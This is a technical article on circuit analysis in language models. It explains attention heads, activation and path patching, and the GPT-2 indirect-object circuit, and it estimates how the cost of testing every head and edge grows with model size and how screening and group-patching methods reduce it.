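# Circuit analysis of very large language models and the cost of testing every attention head

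## Circuits, attention heads and activation patching

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a neural network produces one behaviour. Researchers look for the small set of internal parts that accounts for the behaviour, and the connections between them, then try to work out what each part contributes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In language models, a common unit of study is the attention head. A standard test is activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

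### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are decoder-only transformers. These models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Each token enters as a vector, and that vector then passes through a stack of layers. At every layer two kinds of component add something to it: several attention heads, working in parallel, and one feed-forward block, the MLP. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's update as two additions:

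$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block uses it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits. So for a fixed normalisation, the logits are also a sum, with one term from each head and each MLP.

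An MLP works on each token position separately. Only the heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a head does this in four steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$.
2. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions. A softmax over the scaled products $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ gives weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
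3. It averages the values with those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It multiplies this small result by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries and keys therefore determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what information it moves. The result $r_i$ often has only 64 or 128 dimensions, whereas the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. For speed, software normally joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing the products, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

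An attention pattern is easy to plot and can suggest what a head does, but testing that suggestion requires an intervention. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the evidence against treating the pattern as an explanation. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different patterns could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found the same year that removing the most attended tokens often changed little.

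### Patching one head, step by step

Circuit analysts treat the model as a graph. Each node is a head, an MLP, or an input to one of these, such as a head's query. An edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is a direct input to the second. Since all heads and MLPs read from the same residual stream, each head has an edge to every node in later layers. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that accounts for one behaviour. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) still uses these terms to study how an anchor in the prompt draws a model away from the correct option.

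The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Activation patching needs a second, matched prompt that changes the detail the behaviour depends on. Let the clean prompt be the sentence above, and the counterfactual prompt the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts have equal length, so their positions line up. The procedure is then:

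1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record a metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with its saved counterfactual value, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Record the metric again. A large fall means that the head carries information about which name appears twice.
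5. Restore the head, pick another, and repeat steps 3 and 4, at the price of one more run per head.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching node $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{cf}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the metric and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the counterfactual prompt; they then average over many prompt pairs. Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the logit difference so that the clean run scores 1 and the counterfactual run 0. With made-up numbers: if the clean run gives +4, the counterfactual run −4 and the patched run +2, the patched run scores 0.75, and this one head accounts for a quarter of the gap.

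The logit difference is a useful metric because it is unaffected by components that merely predict that a name comes next, which raise the logits of both names equally. It is also close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream, unlike probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The metric can still mislead when the unpatched run strongly favours the wrong name, because any patch that simply damages the model then brings the two names' logits closer together and looks like an improvement.

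The choice of counterfactual matters at least as much, because patching only finds components that handle the *difference* between the two prompts. These are Heimersheim and Nanda's options, fitted to the sentence above:

| Names in the counterfactual | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the indirect object's name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | its name only, since the position stays the same |
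| Mary and John … Anna | whether any name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the components involved in the task |

Patching can give different results depending on its direction. The steps above copy counterfactual values into a clean run ("noising"), which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean values into a counterfactual run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them has no effect because the other still works, while denoising identifies both. If the behaviour requires both heads, noising them one at a time identifies both, while denoising them one at a time identifies neither.

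### Edges, and direct against total effect

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it, so the measured change is the head's total effect through all routes. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain the distinction between direct and total effects with three nodes. A feeds into B both directly and through C, so overwriting A changes B by both routes.

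To measure the direct effect alone, a researcher patches the edge from A to B. A keeps its clean value for everything else, and only B receives an altered input. The additive residual stream makes this simple. If $x$ is the input to B before normalisation, the researcher replaces it with

$$x - A(\text{clean}) + A(\text{counterfactual})$$

C still receives the clean value of A, so the indirect route contributes nothing to the change in B.

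Wang and colleagues used a variant they named path patching, which takes four runs of the model. The first two collect the values on the clean and counterfactual prompts. In the third, they patch the sending head, freeze all other heads at their clean values, recompute the MLPs, and record the resulting input to the receiving component. The fourth run inserts that input at the receiver and recomputes everything after it. Their "direct" effect therefore includes routes through MLPs, which the subtraction above excludes, so the two methods can give different numbers for the same pair of heads.

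Head A may influence the model's output only through head B, or it may influence the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components (nodes) can't distinguish these two arrangements, but patching the paths between components (edges) can.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. (A later test of the same model, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it is easier for "Mary" to beat "John" than to beat the whole vocabulary.)

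Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. First they patched the direct path from each head to the logits, and only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Three of these, the name movers, act at the final word "to". On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and they copy whatever name they attend to into the output. Next, the researchers patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These depend on heads that act at the second "John". Some of those attend to the first "John". Others, the induction heads, attend to the word after it, relying on previous-token heads that have copied "John" to that position.

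The circuit detects that a name has occurred twice, suppresses attention to that name, and then copies the remaining one. Much of the suppression signal encodes position. When Wang and colleagues changed the S-inhibition heads' output to indicate the wrong position in the sentence, the logit difference shifted more than twice as much as when they changed the name it indicated.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of a head and a token position. One class, the negative name movers, lowers the logit of the name it attends to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Another, the backup name movers, was discovered by accident. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the negative name movers had weakened.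 Wang and colleagues picked out eight backups, which had contributed little while the name movers were intact. They guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

Removing one head at a time makes a head with backups look less important than it is. Restoring heads one at a time can also miss parts of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda did so on this task, with the same kind of name swap as in the steps above, three of the four S-inhibition heads passed their threshold, but only one of the three name movers did. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had taken path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

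### Faithfulness

Researchers need to test a proposed circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when they patch or remove everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. The circuit alone gave a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They left the MLPs running throughout, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the figure applies only to the attention heads.

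A circuit can have high faithfulness and still be missing parts. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head version, because leaving out heads that work against the right answer inflates the score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked that the two still behaved alike. They did for random selections, but a search for the worst case found selections where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One prediction of the account was confirmed. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors, and adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model rated the wrong name more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%.

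Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the same kind of test from sets of heads to sets of complete paths from input to output. They tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs. Its paths explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding paths in which first-layer heads attend to their own position raised that to 48.6%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained even though the account had identified the right heads.

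### Frontier scale and access to weights

GPT-2 small, the model Wang and colleagues analyzed, has 117 million parameters. "Frontier scale" has no agreed threshold. Here it means the size of the largest current models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, though developers of closed models seldom publish the figure. Both size and limited access make it hard to repeat the analysis on such models. Patching requires reading and overwriting values in the middle of a run, which a service that returns only text does not allow. Outside researchers can therefore patch only models with open weights, and head-level work on closed models has to come from the companies that built them. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, work at Google DeepMind and studied the company's own Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads.

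## How the cost of testing every head and connection grows with model size

Activation patching takes one run of the model per tested component. Testing every component therefore takes the compute for one run multiplied by the number of components, and both rise with model size. The number of components and connections also depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. For GPT-2 small, published counts of the connections range from about 2,000 to nearly 600,000.

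### Nodes

The simplest division makes each head one node. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues usually treated a head at each token position as a separate node, since a head can matter at one position and not at another. Kramár and colleagues also split every head into four sites: its query, key, value, and output before multiplication by the output matrix. They kept the output as a separate site because patching it can reveal a head's function when patching the query can't, for instance when the query is the same on both prompts and patching it changes nothing.

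With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $T$ tokens in the prompt, this gives

$$\text{attention nodes} = 4 \times L \times H \times T$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so 576 sites, or about 590,000 nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, which gives 5,120 heads, 20,480 sites and about 21 million nodes on a prompt of the same length. Testing the hidden units (neurons) inside its MLPs as well would add 2.7 billion nodes by Kramár and colleagues' count, roughly 128 times as many as the heads contribute.

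Most of these nodes are copies of the same site at different positions. Patching a site at all positions at once reduces the number of tests for Chinchilla from 21 million to 20,480, but the result no longer shows where in the prompt the head acts. In the indirect-object circuit, it would not distinguish heads that act at the second "John" from heads that act at the final "to".

### The compute for one sweep

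A common rule of thumb puts a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) at two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens that is

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}024 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{14}$$

operations. Repeating the run for each of 21 million nodes takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations for a single pair of clean and counterfactual prompts. A GPU that sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 87 days.

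Training gives a sense of scale. It costs roughly three times as much per token as a forward pass, because computing the gradients takes about twice the work of the forward pass itself. Taking the usual figure of 1.4 trillion training tokens for Chinchilla, its training used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, as much as full attention sweeps over some 200 prompt pairs. The parameter count multiplies both sides of this comparison and so cancels out. With $D$ training tokens,

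$$\text{pairs} = \frac{3D}{4LHT^2} = \frac{3 \times 1.4 \times 10^{12}}{4 \times 80 \times 64 \times 1{,}024^2} \approx 196$$

Two hundred pairs is a reasonable number, since even the reduced indirect-object task that Kramár and colleagues used, with only six names, has 120. Testing every neuron in Chinchilla on one pair would take about two thirds of the compute used to train the model.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and a careful researcher could use much less compute. Patching a node leaves earlier layers and earlier token positions unchanged, so software that saves those values needs to recompute only about a quarter of the run on average. Prompt length matters even more, because a longer prompt has more nodes and also requires more compute for each run. Total compute therefore grows with the square of the length, and sweeping a 1,024-token prompt takes about 4,000 times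 as much as sweeping a 16-token one. Kramár and colleagues note that patching large components, such as whole layers, on short prompts is popular and poses no performance problem. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, the time GPUs spend waiting for data, and memory, which can run out before compute does.

These details have less effect on how much the compute grows from one model to the next. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 36 times as many heads, so a full sweep at equal prompt length takes about 21,000 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues estimate that exhaustive sweeps of state-of-the-art models would take millions to billions of forward passes. The largest model in their own experiments had 12 billion parameters, and they often used only one prompt pair because calculating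 the exact effects for comparison took so much compute.

### Edges

Edges multiply faster than nodes, because every head can read from every head in every earlier layer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives a full count for a graph without token positions. It adds up four groups:

1. Between heads. There are $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of an earlier and a later layer, with $H^2$ pairs of heads in each. The later head reads the earlier one through three separate inputs (query, key and value), which makes $\tfrac{3}{2}L(L-1)H^2$ edges.
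2. Between heads and everything else in the layers. Each head reads the token embedding and all earlier MLPs, again through three inputs, and each MLP reads all heads in its own and earlier layers. That adds $2L(L+1)H$.
3. Into MLPs from the embedding and from earlier MLPs: $\tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1)$.
4. Into the final output from every component and the embedding: $L(H+1)+1$.

For GPT-2 small, the groups contain 28,512, 3,744, 78 and 157 edges, for a total of 32,491. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses the same total. The first group contains most of the edges, and its share grows with model size, so the total is approximately $1.5 \times L^2 \times H^2$. Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer multiplies the number of edges by about 16 but the total number of heads by only four.

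The formula also holds for a second model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters. For the model's 40 layers of 40 heads each, the formula gives 3,877,661. The difference of 4,841 is exactly the number of edges that leave the token embedding, so the paper's count presumably excludes them. For Chinchilla, the formula gives about 39.7 million edges.

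Bhaskar and colleagues also timed an exact search, ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and discards those with little effect. On GPT-2 small with a single H100 GPU, it took 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, for 200 examples of the indirect-object task, and more than twice that for 400. If the time grows with both the number of edges and the number of parameters, the 200-example search would take about eight years on one such GPU for CodeLlama-13B and more than 400 years for Chinchilla. These estimates are probably too high, since a small model leaves much of a GPU idle, but no plausible correction makes the search practical. Bhaskar and colleagues also conclude that ACDC can't scale to billion-parameter models.

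Researchers can draw a much smaller graph by treating all the heads in a layer as sharing one input. An edge then runs from one earlier head to a whole attention layer instead of to one head's query, key or value. Counting edges this way gives exactly the 2,041 that *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports for GPT-2 small. The count grows with $L^2 \times H$, and Chinchilla would have about 421,000 edges instead of 39.7 million. A test on such an edge can show that some head in layer 20 uses a given earlier head's output, but not which head does, or whether the output affects where that head attends or what it copies.

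Keeping token positions separate increases the number of edges to test. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) treats the same edge at two positions as two edges. It also adds edges inside each head, from the keys and values at earlier positions to the output at a later one. On one version of the indirect-object task, with sentences of under 20 tokens, this gives about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. The number of edges inside heads grows with the square of the prompt length. Even without those edges, Chinchilla would have more than 40 billion position-specific edges on a 1,024-token prompt, and testing them all individually on a single prompt pair would take about ten times the compute of training the model.

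Ignoring positions takes less computation but can distort the result. An edge may help at one position and hurt at another, and the two effects cancel when added together. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%.

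Almost all the connections tested in an exhaustive edge sweep turn out not to matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* varied the search settings while collecting GPT-2 small's circuits for one task, completing a date range with a later year. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared in a circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The share of tests wasted may grow with model size. *Circuit Condensation* trained models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer parts, and the resulting circuits were similar in size in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B's graph has 22 times as many edges. The median share of edges kept fell from 7.5% in GPT-2 small to 0.37% in Qwen3-4B. However, the link between graph size and the share kept was not statistically significant across all the tested tasks and models, and circuits in models without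 this extra training may behave differently.

### Designs that change the count

The formulas assume that every layer has the same number of heads and that every head has its own query, key and value. Many recent models break one or both assumptions.

Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is usually listed as having 126 layers, each with 128 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values. Counting a separate key and value for every query head gives about 391 million edges. Counting each shared key and value once reduces the attention inputs per layer from 384 to $128 + 2 \times 8 = 144$, and the total to about 147 million edges.

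Both counts are valid because they describe different experiments. Patching a shared key changes the behaviour of all 16 heads that use it. Software can also give each head its own copy of the key and patch one copy, which isolates how that head uses it. Patching only the shared keys takes fewer tests but gives less detail about individual heads, whether or not sharing keys also makes the circuits more compact.

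In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Extra experts add parameters but not heads, and most experts stay idle on any given token, so a run takes much less compute than the total parameter count suggests. Testing every head therefore takes less compute than in an ordinary model of the same total size. This saving disappears if the researcher treats each expert as a separate node. With 128 experts in every layer, a model of Chinchilla's shape would have about 195 million edges, five times as many as with ordinary layers. The router may also send a token to different experts on the two prompts, in which case a patch upstream of the router can change which components run.

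Hybrid models have fewer attention heads because only some of their layers use ordinary attention. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis*, an online viewer for attention patterns, covers Qwen3.6-27B, Alibaba's 2026 model with 27 billion parameters. It lists heads in only 16 layers, every fourth one from layer 3 to layer 63, with 24 heads in each. This pattern fits a design in which only those 16 layers compare all pairs of tokens, while the others pass information between tokens by a mechanism that takes less compute, typically a running summary of the text so far. The model would then have 384 ordinary attention heads, fewer than three times as many as GPT-2 small, with about 230 times the parameters.

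| Model | Layers × heads | Attention nodes on 1,024 tokens | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 0.59 million | 32,491 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 × 40 | 6.6 million | 3.9 million |
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 × 64 | 21 million | 39.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, own keys and values | 126 × 128 | 66 million | 391 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, shared ones counted once | 126 × 128 | 35 million | 147 million |
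| Qwen3.6-27B, listed heads only | 16 × 24 | 1.6 million | 0.2 million, between heads |

By the same arithmetic, a sweep of Qwen3.6-27B's listed heads on one prompt pair would take about $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, some 35 times fewer than for Chinchilla. This figure is a little misleading because it leaves out the other 48 layers. If those layers also move information between positions, a circuit made only of attention heads could miss a large part of how the model does a task. Those layers need their own nodes, and researchers have less experience dividing them up. If each of these 48 layers had 24 units with three inputs apiece, the number of edges between units would rise from about 207,000 to 3.5 million.

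### Pairs and subsets of heads

Testing every head once would identify the whole circuit only if the heads' effects added up, so that patching two heads together changed the output by the sum of their separate effects. Backup heads violate this condition, because patching a head that has a backup may change little until a researcher also patches the backup. Lieberum and colleagues suspected something similar in Chinchilla when some of their single-node results made little sense.

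Testing pairs would catch this case. Chinchilla has $5{,}120 \times 5{,}119 / 2$, or about 13.1 million, pairs of heads. Even with all token positions patched together, testing every pair on one 1,024-token prompt pair would take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, close to the number needed for the position-by-position sweep of single sites. Testing pairs would still miss cases where a third head can take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Chinchilla has about 22 billion triples, and testing them all would take more than five times as much compute as training the model.

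A circuit can be any subset of a model's heads, so a model with $n$ heads has $2^n$ possible circuits. For Chinchilla, that is about $10^{1541}$. Even in GPT-2 small, where the indirect-object circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads. No one can check them all, so any exact method would have to rule out most subsets without testing them.

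### How hard the exact search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether such shortcuts exist. They turned common circuit questions into formal problems and worked out how the time to solve them must grow with network size. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of neurons without attention, and treated circuits as sets of neurons.

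Adolfi and colleagues proved that a problem closely resembling activation patching is NP-complete. Given a network, one source input and a set of other inputs, the problem is to find at most $k$ neurons such that copying their values from the source input into a run on any of the others produces the source input's output. Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on a given input is also NP-complete, as is finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

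All three problems remain hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms for finding a circuit close to the smallest possible one, under several definitions of "close", including ones that allow the algorithm to be wrong occasionally. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs, not just on given ones, is in a class of problems believed to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

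In their framework, checking for backup behaviour is a robustness problem, that of deciding whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen group. This is also intractable in general. It becomes manageable when the group is small, because the amount of computation then grows explosively only with the size of the group, not with the size of the whole network. If the same approach is applied to attention heads, a group of 20 candidates has about a million subsets, which is a feasible number of runs for a small model. A researcher who already has a good shortlist of heads can therefore check it for backups, but the result doesn't provide a way to find that shortlist.

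Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which need not be the smallest, is also tractable. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. A search can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. This must happen at some step, because the whole network reproduces its own output and, in any interesting case, the empty one does not. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, and removing the next neuron breaks it. Every other neuron in the circuit may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC succeeds when it does because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They also think this explains why its circuits often include unnecessary parts and vary so much with the task and the settings.

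Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, these theorems rule out a fast general method that always finds the smallest circuit of neurons. They don't prove that circuit analysis of large models is impossible, because they describe the worst case over all networks, and trained networks might have a regular structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think the evidence so far points against it. Several of the problems can also be translated into Boolean satisfiability, which is also NP-complete but has solvers that often work well in practice. The theorems don't directly cover attention heads. They bear on the search for circuits of neurons in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs, but a search over a few thousand heads is a different and much smaller problem.

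*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) cites the hardness result and, instead of searching for a subset of edges, redefines a circuit as a list of scores, one for each edge. Each score is the average change in performance when that edge alone is removed. Comparing the lists shows whether a model uses similar parts for, say, adding numbers of different lengths. Computing the list exactly takes one test per edge, more than 79,000 for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b, so the number of tests again grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The scores still don't detect backups, because each comes from removing a single edge.

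## Reducing the number of exact tests

Researchers can avoid testing every head and still rely on real interventions. They can use a quickly computed score to choose which heads to patch, patch many heads together, discard most of the model before the search begins, or reduce the compute each run needs. Some of these methods change how total compute grows with model size, while others only divide it by a constant.

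Any shortlist of heads will have mistakes, and some take more compute to find than others. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching the shortlisted nodes, which takes one run each, reveals the unimportant ones. An important node missing from the list is a worse problem, because finding it means testing everything else.

### Direct logit attribution

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can calculate what each component adds to the logits from one ordinary run. Direct logit attribution does this by multiplying a component's output at the last token position by the unembedding matrix. For the sentence about Mary and John, head $h$ contributes

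$$\text{DLA}(h) = \frac{\text{head}_h(x)}{\sigma} \cdot \left(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}\right)$$

to the logit difference. Here $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' vectors in the unembedding matrix, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. The researcher keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run, so that the contributions still add up to the model's actual logits. With made-up numbers, if the product before normalisation is 6 and $\sigma$ is 4, the head adds 1.5 to the logit difference.

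This takes one run per prompt plus a very small calculation for each component, so the number of runs no longer rises with the number of heads.

The score covers only direct effects. As Kramár and colleagues note, nodes at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the prediction, and the method can't find any node that matters only through other nodes. In the indirect-object circuit, it would pick out the name movers, but the heads that detect the second "John" would score zero because they act at an earlier position. The S-inhibition heads would also score low because, although they act at the final word, they work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. A researcher who patched only the high scorers would find the last step of the circuit and have to work backwards from there. Lieberum and colleagues used direct effects to shortlist heads in Chinchilla.

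Direct attribution has an advantage over patching because it changes nothing in the model, so backup heads do not compensate and mask a head's contribution. It still gives a low score to a backup head that contributes little while the main heads are working.

### Screening heads by their attention patterns

A single run also produces an attention pattern for every head. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tested whether these patterns could show which heads deserve closer study. They used StarCoder2, a family of open code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and between 720 and 1,920 heads. Their procedure had four steps:

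1. They treated attention patterns as images of 256 by 256 pixels and trained a vision model, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden patches. Training used 72 million patterns and took less than 100 GPU-hours.
2. They ran the code models on 11 tasks, mostly filling gaps in Java files, with 10,000 inputs per task. AP-MAE converted every head's pattern into a vector of 512 numbers.
3. They clustered the vectors separately for each head, which sorted that head's patterns into types.
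4. For each task except one made of random tokens, they trained a classifier to predict from the pattern types whether the model's answer was correct. They then calculated how much each head contributed to the classifier's prediction.

The classifiers were right 55% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best at predicting whether the 15-billion-parameter model would end a line correctly. For variable names, strings and true/false values, accuracy was only 55% to 60%, about the same as for randomly chosen gaps. A few heads carried most of the information, and these heads differed between tasks.

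Katzy and colleagues then checked the scores by setting the outputs of high-scoring and low-scoring heads to zero on 2,000 completions, half of them originally wrong. On line endings in the largest model, removing a few such heads corrected 271 more completions than it broke, a net gain of 13.6% of the 2,000. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use of a model that is usually right, because there would be fewer errors to correct. The best result for strings was a net gain of 112 completions. Removing more heads, between 100 and 400 in the cases they describe, made every correct answer wrong, while removing the same number at random did gradual damage.

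The intervention is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter, but a list of several hundred heads is far from a circuit. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that the method highlights heads without explaining them. Attention patterns also show where a head attends but not what it copies.

Unlike exact testing, screening doesn't need more runs as the number of heads grows. But it needs many runs at the start. For the 15-billion-parameter model, 10,000 runs would be enough to patch all 1,920 heads on five prompt pairs. Screening makes more sense if researchers can reuse the vision model. AP-MAE models trained on one size of StarCoder2 could reconstruct patterns from the other sizes, with errors up to about 40% higher.

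### Patching many heads at once

Patching a group of heads together can rule out the whole group in one run. If the output barely changes, probably none of the heads matters, unless their effects cancel or a head outside the group compensates.

The simplest scheme, which Kramár and colleagues call Blocks, randomly assigns nodes to blocks of equal size and patches each block as a unit. It then tests individual nodes, starting with those in the block that had the largest effect. With $N$ nodes, of which $k$ matter, and blocks of size $B$, the search takes at most about $N/B$ runs to test the blocks and $kB$ runs to test the nodes inside the important ones. The total is smallest when $B = \sqrt{N/k}$, which gives $2\sqrt{kN}$ runs.

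Their Hierarchical scheme splits important blocks into smaller blocks, and splits those again until single nodes remain. If each split halves a block, a search that starts with $k$ blocks takes at most $k + 2k\log_2(N/k)$ runs.

Random subsets work differently. Each run patches a new subset $\eta$, which includes every node independently with probability $p$. The estimated effect of node $n$ is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \text{mean effect of subsets with } n \; - \; \text{mean effect of subsets without } n$$

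Every run therefore gives some information about every node. The estimator assumes that effects add up:

$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n \in \eta} I(n)$$

If they do, the random error in each estimate after $m$ runs on one prompt pair is about $\sqrt{\sum I(n)^2 / m}$. This error depends on how many nodes have large effects and hardly at all on the model's total number of nodes. The following figures apply these formulas to Chinchilla's 20,480 attention sites, patched at all token positions together, assuming that 20 of them matter equally.

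| Method | Runs per prompt pair | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| One site at a time | $N$ | 20,480 |
| Blocks of 32 | $2\sqrt{kN}$ | 1,280 |
| Repeated halving | $k + 2k\log_2(N/k)$ | 420 |
| Random subsets | roughly proportional to $k$ | about 1,000, for an error of 14% of one site's effect |

All three group methods make the number of runs grow more slowly than $N$, but only if the number of important nodes grows more slowly than the model. If a fixed share of the nodes matters at every model size, the number of runs is again proportional to $N$, and the methods reduce it only by a constant factor.

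The figures also depend on additivity. Suppose a researcher samples subsets of just two heads, A and B, with $p = 0.5$, so that all four subsets are equally likely:

| Heads patched | Change in logit difference if effects add | Change if A and B back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −3 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |
| **Estimate for A** | **−3** | **−2** |

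In the middle column, the estimate equals the effect of patching A alone. In the right-hand column, patching A alone has no effect, but the estimate is −2. Kramár and colleagues show that when nodes interact in pairs, the estimator's bias is $p$ times the sum of the node's interactions with all others, which here is $0.5 \times (-4)$.

This bias can be useful, because it reveals a pair of backups that a full sweep of single heads would miss. With $p = 0.01$ the estimate would be only −0.04, too small to distinguish from the noise. Raising $p$ makes backups easier to detect, but every run then patches a large share of the model, which may destroy the behaviour. Repeated halving handles backups badly, because a block that contains both A and B has a large effect, but neither half has any if the next split separates them. Heads with opposite effects, such as a name mover and a negative name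 mover, can also cancel out within a block.

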